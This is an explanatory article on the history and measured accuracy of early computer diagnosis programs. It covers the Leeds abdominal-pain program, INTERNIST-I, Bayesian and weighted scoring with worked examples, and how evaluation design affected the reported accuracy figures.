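# How accurate early computer diagnosis programs were in clinical evaluations

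## What diagnosis programs do and how their accuracy is measured

A diagnosis program is software that takes a patient's findings and returns one or more possible diagnoses. A finding is a single item of patient data, such as a symptom (chest pain), a physical sign (an enlarged liver) or a test result (a raised white cell count). Most programs return a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the findings, usually with the most likely at the top. Medical papers also use other names for this software, including expert system, diagnostic decision support system and differential diagnosis generator.

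The first diagnosis programs date from the 1960s. In 1971 a team in Leeds, England, ran one alongside hospital surgeons on patients with sudden abdominal pain, and in the same decade a group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-I, which was designed to cover all of internal medicine. By the mid-1990s doctors could buy several general programs, including DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR (Quick Medical Reference). Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, found eleven general programs in the research literature, at least six of which were no longer on sale. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s, is still running. Its developers recently compared it with large language models, the general-purpose AI models trained on text that are used in products such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

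Diagnosis programs are meant to help doctors avoid errors. Riches and colleagues cite estimates that 10 to 15% of diagnoses are wrong in most areas of medicine. A doctor may not think of a rare disease, may hold on to the first explanation that came to mind, or may overrate the likelihood of a disease seen last week. A computer's memory is not subject to these errors. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, who work at the laboratory that built DXplain, make this argument for the program in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025).

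Developers disagreed about how much to attempt. Hasman (1999) reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that Tim de Dombal, who led the Leeds work, thought a program should make up for human weaknesses and leave human strengths alone. The Pittsburgh project was more ambitious. Jack Myers, a prominent physician there, wanted to put some of his own diagnostic expertise into a computer.

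### What goes in

Each early program had a fixed vocabulary, and the user had to enter every finding as the nearest permitted term. DXplain still works this way. Its users search a dictionary for each term and can enter laboratory results only as relative values such as "high" or "normal". A large language model, by contrast, accepts a case written in ordinary prose.

The program's answer therefore depends partly on which findings the user chooses to enter. Feldman and colleagues had three doctors read each case and mark the findings that mattered for the diagnosis. In a sample of the cases, all three agreed on only about a fifth of the findings that any of them had marked. Two competent users could easily enter different findings for the same patient.

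A program's knowledge base contains its diseases and findings, and the weights or probabilities that link them. The Leeds program chose among seven categories of abdominal pain, while INTERNIST-I held over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that this knowledge base represented 15 person-years of work. DXplain now holds more than 2,680 diseases. Choosing among seven diagnoses is a different task from choosing among 500, so accuracy on one is a poor guide to accuracy on the other.

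### Ranking by Bayes' theorem

A program can rank diseases by calculating how probable each one is, using Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule of probability. The calculation requires estimates of how common each disease is among similar patients and how often each finding occurs in each disease.

The theorem is easiest to use with odds. If 28 patients in 100 have appendicitis, the odds of appendicitis are 28 to 72, or about 0.39. The rule is then

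odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the frequency of the finding in appendicitis divided by its frequency in the rival diseases. Suppose the finding is four times as common in appendicitis as in its rivals. The new odds are 0.39 × 4, or about 1.56. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 1.56 / 2.56 is about 61%. A single finding has moved appendicitis from 28% to 61%.

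Counting patients gives the same result. Suppose 280 of 1,000 people with abdominal pain have appendicitis, and the finding occurs in 60% of those 280 and 15% of the other 720. The finding then occurs in 168 people with appendicitis and 108 people with something else. Of these 276 people, 168 have appendicitis, which is again 61%.

The program repeats this step for the next finding, with 1.56 as the new starting odds. If that finding is twice as common in appendicitis, the odds rise to 3.11 and the probability to about 76%. This shortcut gives the wrong answer when the two findings tend to occur together. With several possible diseases, the program multiplies each disease's starting probability by the frequencies of all the patient's findings in that disease, then scales the results to add up to 100%. Because the 100% covers only the diseases in the knowledge base, a patient with any other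 disease still gets a full set of probabilities for diseases they don't have.

The starting probability matters as much as the findings. Hasman points out that it depends on a hospital's referral policy, because the mix of diseases on the ward changes when family doctors send in more mild cases. If only 10% of patients had appendicitis, the same finding would raise the probability to 31%. The Leeds team took its numbers from records of real patients, so they were reliable for Leeds but less certain elsewhere.

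### Ranking by hand-set weights

Counting patients is feasible for seven categories of abdominal pain but was impractical for 500 diseases and thousands of findings. Miller and colleagues wrote that in most cases the medical literature did not contain true frequencies, so the Pittsburgh group reviewed what had been published, consulted expert clinicians and used their judgment to set the frequencies.

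Their entry for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, shows why each finding needed two numbers. Fever gets a 4 out of 5 for frequency because most patients with the disease have one. It gets a 0 for how strongly it suggests the disease because it occurs in so many other illnesses. A program of this type adds points for findings that fit a disease, subtracts points for findings that do not, and ranks the diseases by their totals.

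A disease with a total of 200 points ranks above one with 180, but neither total measures how likely the disease is. Both approaches appeared in commercial programs. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) describes Iliad as giving an estimated probability for each diagnosis and QMR as relying on five-point scales.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' theorem into addition, so a Bayesian program also adds up weights, each the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The difference is in where the weights come from. Hasman recalls that researchers of the period tried a range of methods and found that the relevance of the data affected performance more than the choice of method did.

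### Why one program can have several accuracies

Accuracy has a settled meaning for a blood test, whose yes-or-no result is either right or wrong, but that meaning does not fit a program that prints a list of diseases. Riches and colleagues note that most studies still reported "diagnostic accuracy", meaning the share of runs in which the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on a list of variable length. A clearer name for this figure is the retrieval rate. The top-one rate is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis comes first, and the top-five rate is the share in which it is among the first five.

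Ten invented cases show how far apart these figures can lie.

| Case | Right diagnosis | Its place on the program's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia | 1 |
| 2 | Gout | 1 |
| 3 | Pulmonary embolism | 3 |
| 4 | Infective endocarditis | 5 |
| 5 | Sarcoidosis | 8 |
| 6 | Addison's disease | 14 |
| 7 | Temporal arteritis | 31 |
| 8 | Aortic dissection | Not listed |
| 9 | Tuberculous meningitis | Not listed |
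| 10 | Whipple's disease | Not listed; absent from the knowledge base |

The right diagnosis comes first in two of the ten cases, so the top-one rate is 20%. It is among the first five in four cases, so the top-five rate is 40%. It appears somewhere on the list in seven, so the retrieval rate is 70%. Any of these three rates could be reported as the program's accuracy.

Which measure matters depends on how the program is used. A doctor who wants a reminder of forgotten possibilities might be willing to read down to the 14th diagnosis on a list. Reading down to the 31st is harder to justify, but early programs did produce lists that long. Riches and colleagues report that Meditel listed an average of about 41 diagnoses per case in one study and 47 in another, and that QMR averaged about 49 in a third.

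Researchers also choose their own cut-off for how far down the list a diagnosis can appear and still count. Feldman and colleagues counted only the first 25 diagnoses, which would lower the 70% above to 60%. *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*, a review of 61 studies, found cut-offs from 1 to 100, most often 10, and concluded that comparing the results made no sense.

The true diagnosis in case 10 is not in the program's knowledge base. Coverage is the share of test cases whose true diagnosis is in the knowledge base, here nine out of ten, or 90%. It limits the retrieval rate, since no ranking method can retrieve a missing disease. Some studies exclude uncovered cases, which here would raise the retrieval rate from 70% to 78% (seven out of nine) with no change to the program. Excluding them is reasonable when judging the ranking method, but it would mislead a doctor, who can't know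 beforehand whether a patient's disease is covered.

Ten cases are also too few to give a precise estimate, since seven hits out of ten are consistent with a true retrieval rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Real evaluations were usually larger, but several used only a few dozen cases. In a study of that size, a difference of ten percentage points between two programs may well be due to chance.

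### Judging the rest of the list

A program could score a perfect retrieval rate by listing every diagnosis in its knowledge base for every patient. Two other measures rely on a panel of experts to decide which diagnoses were worth considering for each patient. Comprehensiveness is the share of the experts' diagnoses that the program listed. Relevance is the share of the program's diagnoses that the experts thought worth considering, so it would be low for a program that listed everything.

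Suppose the experts name ten diagnoses for a patient and the program lists twenty, four of which are among the experts' ten. Comprehensiveness is 40% (four of ten) and relevance is 20% (four of twenty). If the program listed only its first five diagnoses, and three of those were among the experts' ten, relevance would rise to 60% (three of five) but comprehensiveness would fall to 30% (three of ten).

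*A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* points out that a doctor who planned tests around a list of diagnoses with low relevance would have an unworkable plan and would expose the patient to undue risk.

Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, compared seven scores for DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 cases. Whether a program found the right diagnosis in a given case was unrelated to how many diagnoses it suggested, possibly because vague findings produce both long lists and misses. Coverage was associated with success in all four programs, as one would expect. Other relationships, such as the one between relevance and list length, differed from program to program, and Berner and colleagues concluded that no single measure fully describes a program.

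### Deciding what the right answer was

Each of these percentages depends on a reference diagnosis, which the evaluation treats as true. The best reference diagnoses come from direct evidence. Abdominal pain suited the Leeds team partly because the surgeon often saw the cause during the operation. Autopsies, definitive laboratory tests and later follow-up can also establish the diagnosis. Other studies used the diagnosis on the hospital's discharge papers, which may be wrong, or, for invented cases, the diagnosis a panel agreed on.

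Several evaluations used cases from clinicopathological conferences, published teaching cases in which an invited doctor reasons aloud to a diagnosis before the pathology result is revealed. These cases are detailed, have a firm answer, and include a doctor's diagnosis to compare with the program's. They are also much harder than the cases doctors see on an ordinary day. Miller and colleagues chose them to test INTERNIST-I because they were difficult, and warned against using such cases to validate a program for clinical use.

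Evaluations that require a firm reference diagnosis exclude patients whose illness nobody ever explained, and those may be the patients for whom doctors most wanted help.

Even when the true diagnosis is known, somebody must decide whether the program's wording matches it, such as whether "bacterial infection" is good enough when the patient had an infected heart valve. Feldman and colleagues used a list of acceptable synonyms drawn up by the case writers, who had also removed any information that would have given the diagnosis away. A study that leaves in the decisive biopsy result will report higher accuracy than one that stops at the patient's first examination, which is closer to when a doctor would turn to a program.

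### Testing the program, or the doctor who uses it

The simplest way to evaluate a program is to test it alone, by entering cases and counting how often it gives the reference diagnosis. Of the 33 accuracy studies that Riches and colleagues reviewed, 21 were of this type. The result shows what the software can retrieve, but it has to be judged against the difficulty of the cases, since a score of 50% might be poor on routine cases but impressive on ones that most specialists can't diagnose.

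Comparing a program with doctors provides a standard for judging its accuracy, and seven of the 33 studies compared programs with doctors or students. The comparison is fair only if both sides have the same information and are scored by the same rule. A doctor who writes down one diagnosis is at a disadvantage against a program that lists forty.

Neither design shows whether a program helps anyone. A program that gets five cases out of ten right could still help a doctor who gets six. If two of the program's five are cases the doctor missed, the doctor could reach eight by using it, provided the doctor recognizes the correct diagnosis on the program's list. A program can also make a doctor less accurate, when a plausible wrong suggestion leads the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

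Finding out requires testing doctors who use the program, as the remaining five studies did. Friedman and colleagues, for example, asked doctors and medical students to write an ordered list of diagnoses for each case, then consult a program and write the list again. The researchers counted the right answers gained and lost between the two lists.

*The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) provided much of the rationale for this approach. Miller had helped build INTERNIST-I. In the "Greek Oracle" model, a doctor gives the program all the facts and waits for its answer. Miller and Masarie blamed early developers' attachment to this model for part of the field's disappointing progress. If doctors use a program as one aid among several, a hospital needs to know more than how well the program scores on its own.

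In a before-and-after study, a second look at a hard case may improve the answer even without a computer. Unless a comparison group reconsiders the same cases unaided, some of the gain may come from the extra thinking time.

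## The Leeds program for acute abdominal pain, 1971 to 1986

Tim de Dombal's team at the University of Leeds built its program only to diagnose patients who reach hospital with abdominal pain that began within the past week. The surgeon must decide quickly whether to operate. An inflamed appendix may burst during a delay, but an immediate operation may be unnecessary. The team tested its program on these patients as they arrived, and other hospitals continued testing it for two decades.

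### How the program worked

The program gave each patient a probability for each of seven categories. Six were appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), small-bowel obstruction, pancreatitis, a perforated ulcer and diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The seventh, non-specific abdominal pain, was for patients whose doctors never found a cause, either because the pain settled by itself or because the surgeon opened the abdomen and found nothing that needed surgery. The team also put a few minor conditions in this category, such as urinary tract infections.

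The program calculated the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, using frequencies from the case histories of about 600 earlier patients. Before choosing which findings to use, the team checked whether doctors agreed on them. Hasman reports that different clinicians interpreted some findings quite differently. The team dropped those findings and wrote precise definitions for the ones it kept.

A doctor filled in a printed form, a research assistant typed the answers into the computer, and the doctor received a printout in plain English. The category with the highest probability counted as the program's diagnosis. The team compared the program to a stethoscope, a source of evidence that a doctor may overrule.

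### The 1971 trial

The first trial ran from January to the start of December 1971 in one surgical unit at the General Infirmary at Leeds and involved 304 emergency patients. The team excluded a two-week-old baby and an unconscious patient because they could not describe their symptoms, and another patient whose diagnosis stayed in doubt even after an operation.

The program worked from the findings the registrar, a surgeon partway through specialist training, recorded on first seeing the patient. The team also noted the diagnoses made by the registrar, the house surgeon (a junior doctor) and the most senior doctor to see the patient. None of these doctors saw the program's answer while treating the patient. The reference diagnosis usually came from surgery.

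The program's first choice was right for 279 of the 304 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor was right for 242, or 79.6%. Registrars scored 77.0%, and house surgeons scored 72.2% on the 266 patients for whom they gave a diagnosis. The difference between the program and the senior doctors was far too large to be due to chance.

| Reference diagnosis | Patients | Program right | Most senior doctor right |
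|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific pain | 149 | 136 | 117 |
| Appendicitis | 85 | 84 | 75 |
| Cholecystitis | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Pancreatitis | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Perforated ulcer | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Diverticular disease | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Other conditions | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| All patients | 304 | 279 | 242 |

Eight of the 304 patients had conditions that were not in the program's knowledge base, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, so the program could not have diagnosed them. The knowledge base therefore covered 296 patients, or 97%. For two more patients, the doctors could not agree on the findings, so the program had no findings to analyze. The team counted all ten patients as failures. Leaving them out would raise the program's accuracy to 94.9%.

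Some rows contain too few cases to estimate accuracy reliably. Four correct diagnoses out of four for diverticular disease are compatible with a true accuracy rate as low as 40%.

The comparison favored the doctors in one respect. The senior doctor often arrived several hours later, when the physical signs might have become clearer, while the program had to work from the earlier, more puzzling signs. The comparison favored the program in other ways, because its developers ran the trial in the city where they had built it, on a problem they had chosen partly because few diseases cause it.

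### Error or caution?

Of the 304 patients, 149 had non-specific pain, so giving every patient that diagnosis would have been right 49% of the time. The 155 patients with a specific cause are a fairer test of skill. The program diagnosed 143 of them correctly (92%) and the senior doctors 125 (81%), so the program's lead did not depend on the large non-specific group.

The doctors' most common mistake was to diagnose appendicitis in patients with non-specific pain. The senior doctors did this 27 times and the program six times. A surgeon might have good reason to err in this direction. If missing an inflamed appendix does four times as much harm as an unnecessary operation, it makes sense to operate whenever the probability of appendicitis is above 20%. A surgeon who diagnoses appendicitis in patients with a 30% chance of it will be wrong seven times out of ten, but operating is still the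 better decision. A count of correct diagnoses gives both kinds of mistake equal weight.

The surgeons missed ten of the 85 real cases and diagnosed six of those as non-specific pain. All six patients waited more than eight hours for their operation. The program missed only one case and also had fewer false alarms. Greater caution among the surgeons would have led to more false alarms but fewer missed cases, so it cannot fully explain the difference.

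However, some of the 27 false alarms may have been correct. The team classed patients as having non-specific pain if they recovered without surgery and no cause emerged. If a mild appendicitis had settled by itself, a surgeon's correct diagnosis would have counted as an error, while the program would have been credited for a diagnosis of non-specific pain. It is impossible to tell from the trial how often this happened.

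The surgeons performed more than twenty operations that found nothing needing surgery. Nobody had acted on the program's printouts, but the team later calculated that always following its first choice would have led to six such operations, with no delay for any patient with appendicitis.

### Real frequencies against doctors' estimates

The Leeds team ran the same program once with frequencies from real patients and once with clinicians' estimates of how often each finding occurs in each disease. Some researchers of the period had proposed asking experienced doctors for such estimates because they thought the slow work of collecting hundreds of case histories was unnecessary. Hasman reports that the program performed significantly worse with the estimates, and that the team concluded it still needed large surveys of patients.

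Bayes' theorem multiplies the frequencies, so small misjudgments compound. A finding that occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 15% of the rest should multiply the odds of appendicitis by four. A doctor who remembers the textbook description might estimate the first figure at 90%, and the program would multiply the odds by six. Three findings overrated to the same degree make the odds 3.4 times too high, enough to turn a true probability of 50% into a reported 77%.

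The result was a poor sign for programs such as INTERNIST-I, whose frequencies rested largely on expert judgment.

### The doctors improved, then slipped back

The Leeds trial continued until August 1972. de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported on 552 patients, of whom the program diagnosed 91.5% correctly and the senior doctor 81.2%. The program's accuracy had barely changed since the first report.

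The doctors' results improved during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and the rate of unnecessary operations also dropped sharply. Both rates moved back toward their old levels after the trial ended.

The improvement did not last after the researchers left, so something about the trial itself probably caused it, rather than a change such as a new surgeon or a better X-ray service. Several parts of the trial could have contributed. Doctors had to record a fixed set of findings in defined terms, they regularly learned how their diagnoses had turned out, and they knew that researchers were watching. de Dombal and colleagues suggested that doctors had benefited in the short term from the constant feedback and from the discipline of communicating with a computer.

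### Less experienced doctors and less selected patients

The first trial included only patients whom doctors had admitted to hospital, and those doctors had sent many others home. An emergency department sees all of these patients, often earlier in the illness, and a junior doctor usually examines them. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, tested the program in the emergency department of the same Leeds hospital. They saw 1,537 patients over 13 months and excluded 341, for instance because the pain had lasted more than a week or came from some other identifiable condition.

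For the remaining 1,196 patients, the doctors used a structured case sheet and were right in 65.6% of cases. The program was right in 65%, more than 25 percentage points below its earlier result in the same building. The team had built the knowledge base from surgical patients, and the emergency department received people with a wider range of complaints.

Kirkeby and Risø tested a slightly modified version of the program on 77 patients in rural Norway and found a larger coverage problem. The program had no category for the diseases of 18% of the patients, compared with 3% in the original trial. Doctors were right in 65% of cases and the program in 53%. Among the patients it could classify, the program was right about 65% of the time, so the missing categories explain most of its disadvantage.

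### The eight-hospital study of 1986

The largest British test followed in the 1980s, when Adams, Chan and colleagues, including de Dombal, studied 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight hospitals across England (*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, 1986). The program now ran on desktop computers such as the Commodore PET and the Apple IIe, and it compared each new patient with data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

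The researchers tested whether the program helped the doctors who used it, which the 1971 trial had not done. They compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period before the computers arrived with 12,662 from the test period. Their main measure was the diagnostic accuracy of the first doctor to see each patient, usually a junior doctor. They judged accuracy against the diagnosis recorded at discharge.

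The diagnostic accuracy of the first doctor to see each patient rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. The accuracy of the surgical team's diagnosis, made after tests and discussion with colleagues, rose from 57.9% to 74.2%. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. At hospitals that admitted patients directly to the surgical wards, the share of patients with non-specific pain who had an unnecessary operation fell from about 25% to 10%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

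Part of the gain in accuracy came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. In the baseline period, the first doctor wrote down no diagnosis for 14% of patients, and Adams and colleagues counted each blank as an error. In the test period, blanks almost disappeared. Firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common.

Doctors ran the program, or had a research assistant run it, for about three quarters of the patients for whom the study encouraged its use. The program's top diagnosis was right for 3,911 of the 5,739 patients with both a program result and a known final diagnosis, or 68.2%. The figure rose to just over 70% when it included patients whose diagnosis seemed so obvious that the doctor did not use the program.

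The share of patients with non-specific pain matters even more here than it did in 1971. At the three large sites with a computer in the emergency department, 5,825 of 9,150 test-period patients (64%) had non-specific pain. Giving everyone that diagnosis would have come close to the program's score and easily beaten the first doctors' baseline of 45.6%, but it would have sent home every patient with appendicitis. The fall in burst appendices is therefore better evidence of benefit than the rise in accuracy, because doctors could not lower that rate by diagnosing non-specific pain more often.

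### Why accuracy fell from 91.8% to 68.2%

Adams and colleagues attributed the lower figures to the doctors, who were more junior than the registrars in the original trial. Seniority affects the doctors' own scores, and it can also affect the program's, because the program depends on whoever examines the patient to judge correctly whether, for example, the abdominal muscles are tense.

The patients also differed. All those in the 1971 trial had been admitted to a surgical ward, whereas doctors at the three emergency-department sites in the later study admitted fewer than half of the test-period patients. Vague early symptoms make diagnosis harder by any method. The reference diagnosis was also less reliable, because no surgeon had confirmed it for patients who went home without an operation.

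In the 1977 evaluation, Wilson and colleagues got 65% at the same hospital where the program had scored 91.8%, with only the department, doctors and patients changed. The move to new hospitals, where doctors may use words differently and see a different mix of disease, is therefore probably not enough to explain the lower scores there. The high score seems to have depended on having fairly experienced surgeons examine patients whom somebody else had already selected.

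*Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*, a paper from 2015, still cites that score. It gives 40% to 73% as the range of correct diagnoses in earlier studies of acute abdominal pain, and 91.8% as the highest figure reached with aids such as computers and standard forms. However, no doctor in the 1971 trial reached 91.8% with the program's help, because the doctors did not see its answers in time to use them.

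### The form, the computer and the feedback

Hospitals that installed the program also introduced a paper form. The form prompted junior doctors to ask where the pain had started and whether it had moved, and this could improve a diagnosis even without the computer.

Adams and colleagues tested this at four of the eight hospitals by dividing 112 doctors into four groups. One group used only the forms, the second used forms and a computer, the third used forms and received feedback on their own performance, and the fourth had all three.

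The accuracy of the doctors who first saw each patient rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with forms alone, and to 64.8% with forms and a computer. The form therefore accounted for 11 percentage points of the improvement and the computer for about eight more. Accuracy averaged 68% or more at every hospital where doctors had forms, a computer and feedback.

Results from Scotland also suggested that the form itself improved diagnosis. At a hospital in West Lothian, the accuracy of the first doctors to see patients rose from 55% to 77%, although the computer's results came back too late to influence most decisions. However, at some hospitals that lost their computer but kept the forms, the rates of burst appendices and unnecessary operations drifted back toward the old levels.

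de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, added another comparison, using 12,506 patients at a London hospital and one in rural Yorkshire. Doctors did better with forms and computer feedback than with forms alone. They did at least as well with forms and a computer teaching package, which trained them beforehand and gave no opinion on the patient in front of them. Much of the program's value to junior doctors may have come from what they learned about abdominal pain, which they could carry to the bedside without a computer.

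### How far to trust a before-and-after study

Most of the evidence that the program helped doctors comes from comparing one period with a later one, so anything else that changed between the periods could produce the same result. A hospital may hire better junior staff, or family doctors may start referring milder cases. Recorded final diagnoses can also change if a unit starts keeping more careful records after joining a study. People also tend to work better when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

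Adams and colleagues dealt with some of these problems. The two periods were similar in the number and type of patients, and accuracy changed in the same direction at every hospital with a baseline. They decided against randomly assigning patients to have the computer or not, because a doctor who learns from the program will treat later patients differently in both groups. They also argued that introducing the forms, computers and feedback in different combinations at four hospitals corrected for the Hawthorne effect. Doctors with only a form also knew they were being studied, so this knowledge can't easily explain why doctors with a computer did even better.

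Randomly assigning doctors, or whole hospitals, would have been a stronger design. Adams and colleagues describe dividing the doctors into groups but mention no random draw, so one group may have been more able or keener from the start. The study had thousands of patients, but this part of it had only 112 doctors. Patients of the same doctor are not independent tests of the program, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the usual significance calculations need adjusting for this.

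Ten before-and-after comparisons show an average gain of about 17 percentage points, but pooling them does not remove the weakness of their shared design. The gains also varied widely between studies, and doctors' experience seems to explain some of the variation. In a later European project, first doctors' accuracy rose from 48% to 66% overall but changed little at hospitals where a senior surgeon made the first assessment.

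### Sutton's criticism

Graham Sutton, who had worked with the program in Scotland, was the sharpest critic of this research. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) accused the published studies of poor design, bias and selective reporting. He accepted that patients had fared better after the program was introduced, but credited structured forms and feedback, and recommended that future work focus on them.

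Sutton (1989) supported the argument with figures later the same year in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, which tested the existing program and an amended version on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The existing program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and the amended one in 56% to 62%. The doctors were right in 65% of cases at all three hospitals. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

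The accuracy figures are believable, since they are close to what Wilson and colleagues had found in Leeds. But they are an imperfect test of the method. The existing program could not correctly diagnose gynecological or urological conditions, which are common causes of abdominal pain, because it had no categories for them.

The figures also do not establish the conclusion, because a program less accurate than a doctor can still catch some of the doctor's mistakes. The two trials that compared forms alone with forms plus a computer test this more directly, and in both the computer added some benefit. People who had built or promoted the program ran these trials, and the design leaves room for doubt, but a comparison of two accuracy scores does not refute the results.

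### What happened in daily use

Hospitals that adopted the program often stopped using it. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) examines a trial that began in 1987 in seven health districts in north-west England. After 12 months, only two of the seven still used the program routinely.

One obstacle was the time the program took. According to Hasman, a consultation with the desktop version took five minutes and a doctor saw 15 to 20 patients a day, so using it for every patient would take 75 to 100 minutes daily. In the survey that followed the 1986 study, 30% of the doctors who replied complained that the program took too long when they were busy, although almost all of them thought it should be more widely available.

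Staff at another hospital also needed training before they could rely on the program. Hasman notes that doctors at different hospitals understood the same terms differently, and that this could make the program dangerous to use.

### From seven diagnoses to fifteen

The Leeds program had seven categories, so the doctor first had to judge that the patient belonged in one of them. A longer list would have reduced this reliance on the doctor. According to Hasman, however, attempts to extend the program to areas such as gynecological disorders did not succeed, and de Dombal came to believe that a program should stick to a single clinical problem.

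*Evaluation of automatic knowledge acquisition techniques* (Ohmann, Moustakis and colleagues, 1996) compared several techniques by which a computer derives diagnostic rules from patient data. With 15 possible causes of acute abdominal pain, a longer list than in the 1971 trial, their accuracy was between 43% and 48%, about half that trial's figure.

Some of that drop comes simply from using a longer list of diseases. If a program is right for 45 of 50 patients in one broad category and 45 of 50 other patients, its accuracy is 90%. If the broad category is then divided into five diseases with similar symptoms, the program might still place the same 45 patients in the group but pick the right disease for only 30 of them. Its accuracy would fall to 75%, although it separates the original categories as well as before. In Leeds, "non-specific pain" counted as a correct answer for a patient with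 a urinary tract infection, but the same answer is a mistake on a list that includes urinary infections.

The number of categories can't explain the whole difference, because the patients, the doctors and the recorded findings had also changed. The narrow spread of the results suggests that a better technique would not have eliminated the difference. If two diseases produce much the same bedside findings, no method of combining those findings can distinguish them.

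The diagnoses with the lower score may still be more useful, because a surgeon can conclude from "non-specific pain" only that an operation is probably unnecessary, while a correct diagnosis of a urinary infection leads directly to treatment.

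## INTERNIST-I on published hospital cases, 1982

The Pittsburgh group intended INTERNIST-I to cover all of internal medicine, which deals with diseases of the heart, lungs, liver, kidneys and other organs that doctors mostly treat without surgery, and to diagnose several diseases in the same patient. The Leeds program handled only one urgent complaint and assigned each patient to a single category. In 1982 Miller and colleagues published the first systematic evaluation of INTERNIST-I, using 19 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital.

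### From one doctor's reasoning to 500 disease profiles

In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers recalls that the project began because internal medicine had become too large for any one person to know, and because busy doctors often failed to consider the right diagnosis, particularly when the disease was unusual. Myers worked through dozens of published cases with Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and explained the reasoning at every step. Pople then wrote programs to imitate it.

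The first version reasoned from anatomy and from the bodily processes that produce each symptom. It was very slow and often got stuck in loops. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, adds that its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and that a single finding unrelated to any disease could prevent the search from ever reaching an answer. The group's 1972 redesign dropped most of the anatomical and physiological detail and instead matched the patient's findings against a stored profile of each disease. This made the program workable but also led to several of the errors in the 1982 evaluation.

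Writing a disease profile took two to four weeks of full-time work. A volunteer, often a medical student, read 50 to 250 journal articles on the disease and listed the findings that at least two independent groups had reported. The average profile had 85 findings. Myers then tried the profile on a textbook case and on harder published cases. If the program missed the diagnosis, Myers looked for gaps in the profile but filled them only when the medical literature supported the change.

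By 1982 the knowledge base also contained about 2,600 links between its 500 or so diseases, for example where one disease can cause another.

### Three weights for each finding

Each finding in a profile has two weights. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly the finding suggests the disease. A 5 means the finding is pathognomonic, or enough to identify the disease by itself. Frequency, from 1 to 5, measures how often patients with the disease have the finding.

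A third weight, import, is assigned to each finding and is the same for every disease. It runs from 1 to 5 and reflects how important it is to explain the finding. A massively enlarged spleen has an import of 5 because healthy people do not have one, while loss of appetite has an import of 1.

The program uses one of the three weights for each finding, depending on how the patient compares with the profile:

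- If the patient has a finding that is in the profile, the disease gains points for evoking strength.
- If the patient lacks a finding that is in the profile, the disease loses points for frequency.
- If the patient has a finding that is not in the profile, the disease loses points for import.

The weights convert to points as follows.

| Weight | Evoking strength | Frequency | Import |
|---|---|---|---|
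| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The points roughly double with each step in evoking strength. Pople (1982) explains in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* that the group wanted two findings with a strength of 4 to count as much as one with a 5, and two 3s as much as one 4.

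### Scoring one patient

This example uses an invented patient with chronic alcoholism, jaundice (yellow skin), fever, tenderness over the liver and a massively enlarged spleen, but a normal appetite. This table gives the evoking strengths and the frequency from the published profile of alcoholic hepatitis.

| Finding | Patient | Weight used | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | Present | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
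| Tenderness over the liver | Present | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Present | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever | Present | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Loss of appetite | Absent | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Massively enlarged spleen | Present, not in the profile | Import 5 | −40 |
| Total | | | −30 |

Alcoholic hepatitis can still rank first with a negative score, because the program only compares scores with one another. Suppose another liver disease scores −45. Neither disease explains the enlarged spleen, so both lose 40 points for it and the spleen does not affect the 15-point gap between them.

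A liver biopsy now shows Mallory bodies, which are clumps of protein in damaged liver cells. Their evoking strength for alcoholic hepatitis is 3, so the disease's score rises by 20 to −10. If Mallory bodies have an import of 4 and are not in the rival's profile, the rival's score drops by 20 to −65, which widens the gap to 55 points.

The biopsy also shows a particular pattern of white blood cells, again with an evoking strength of 3. If this finding has an import of 4 and the rival cannot explain it, the scores become +10 for alcoholic hepatitis and −85 for the rival, a lead of 95 points.

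### Which diseases compete

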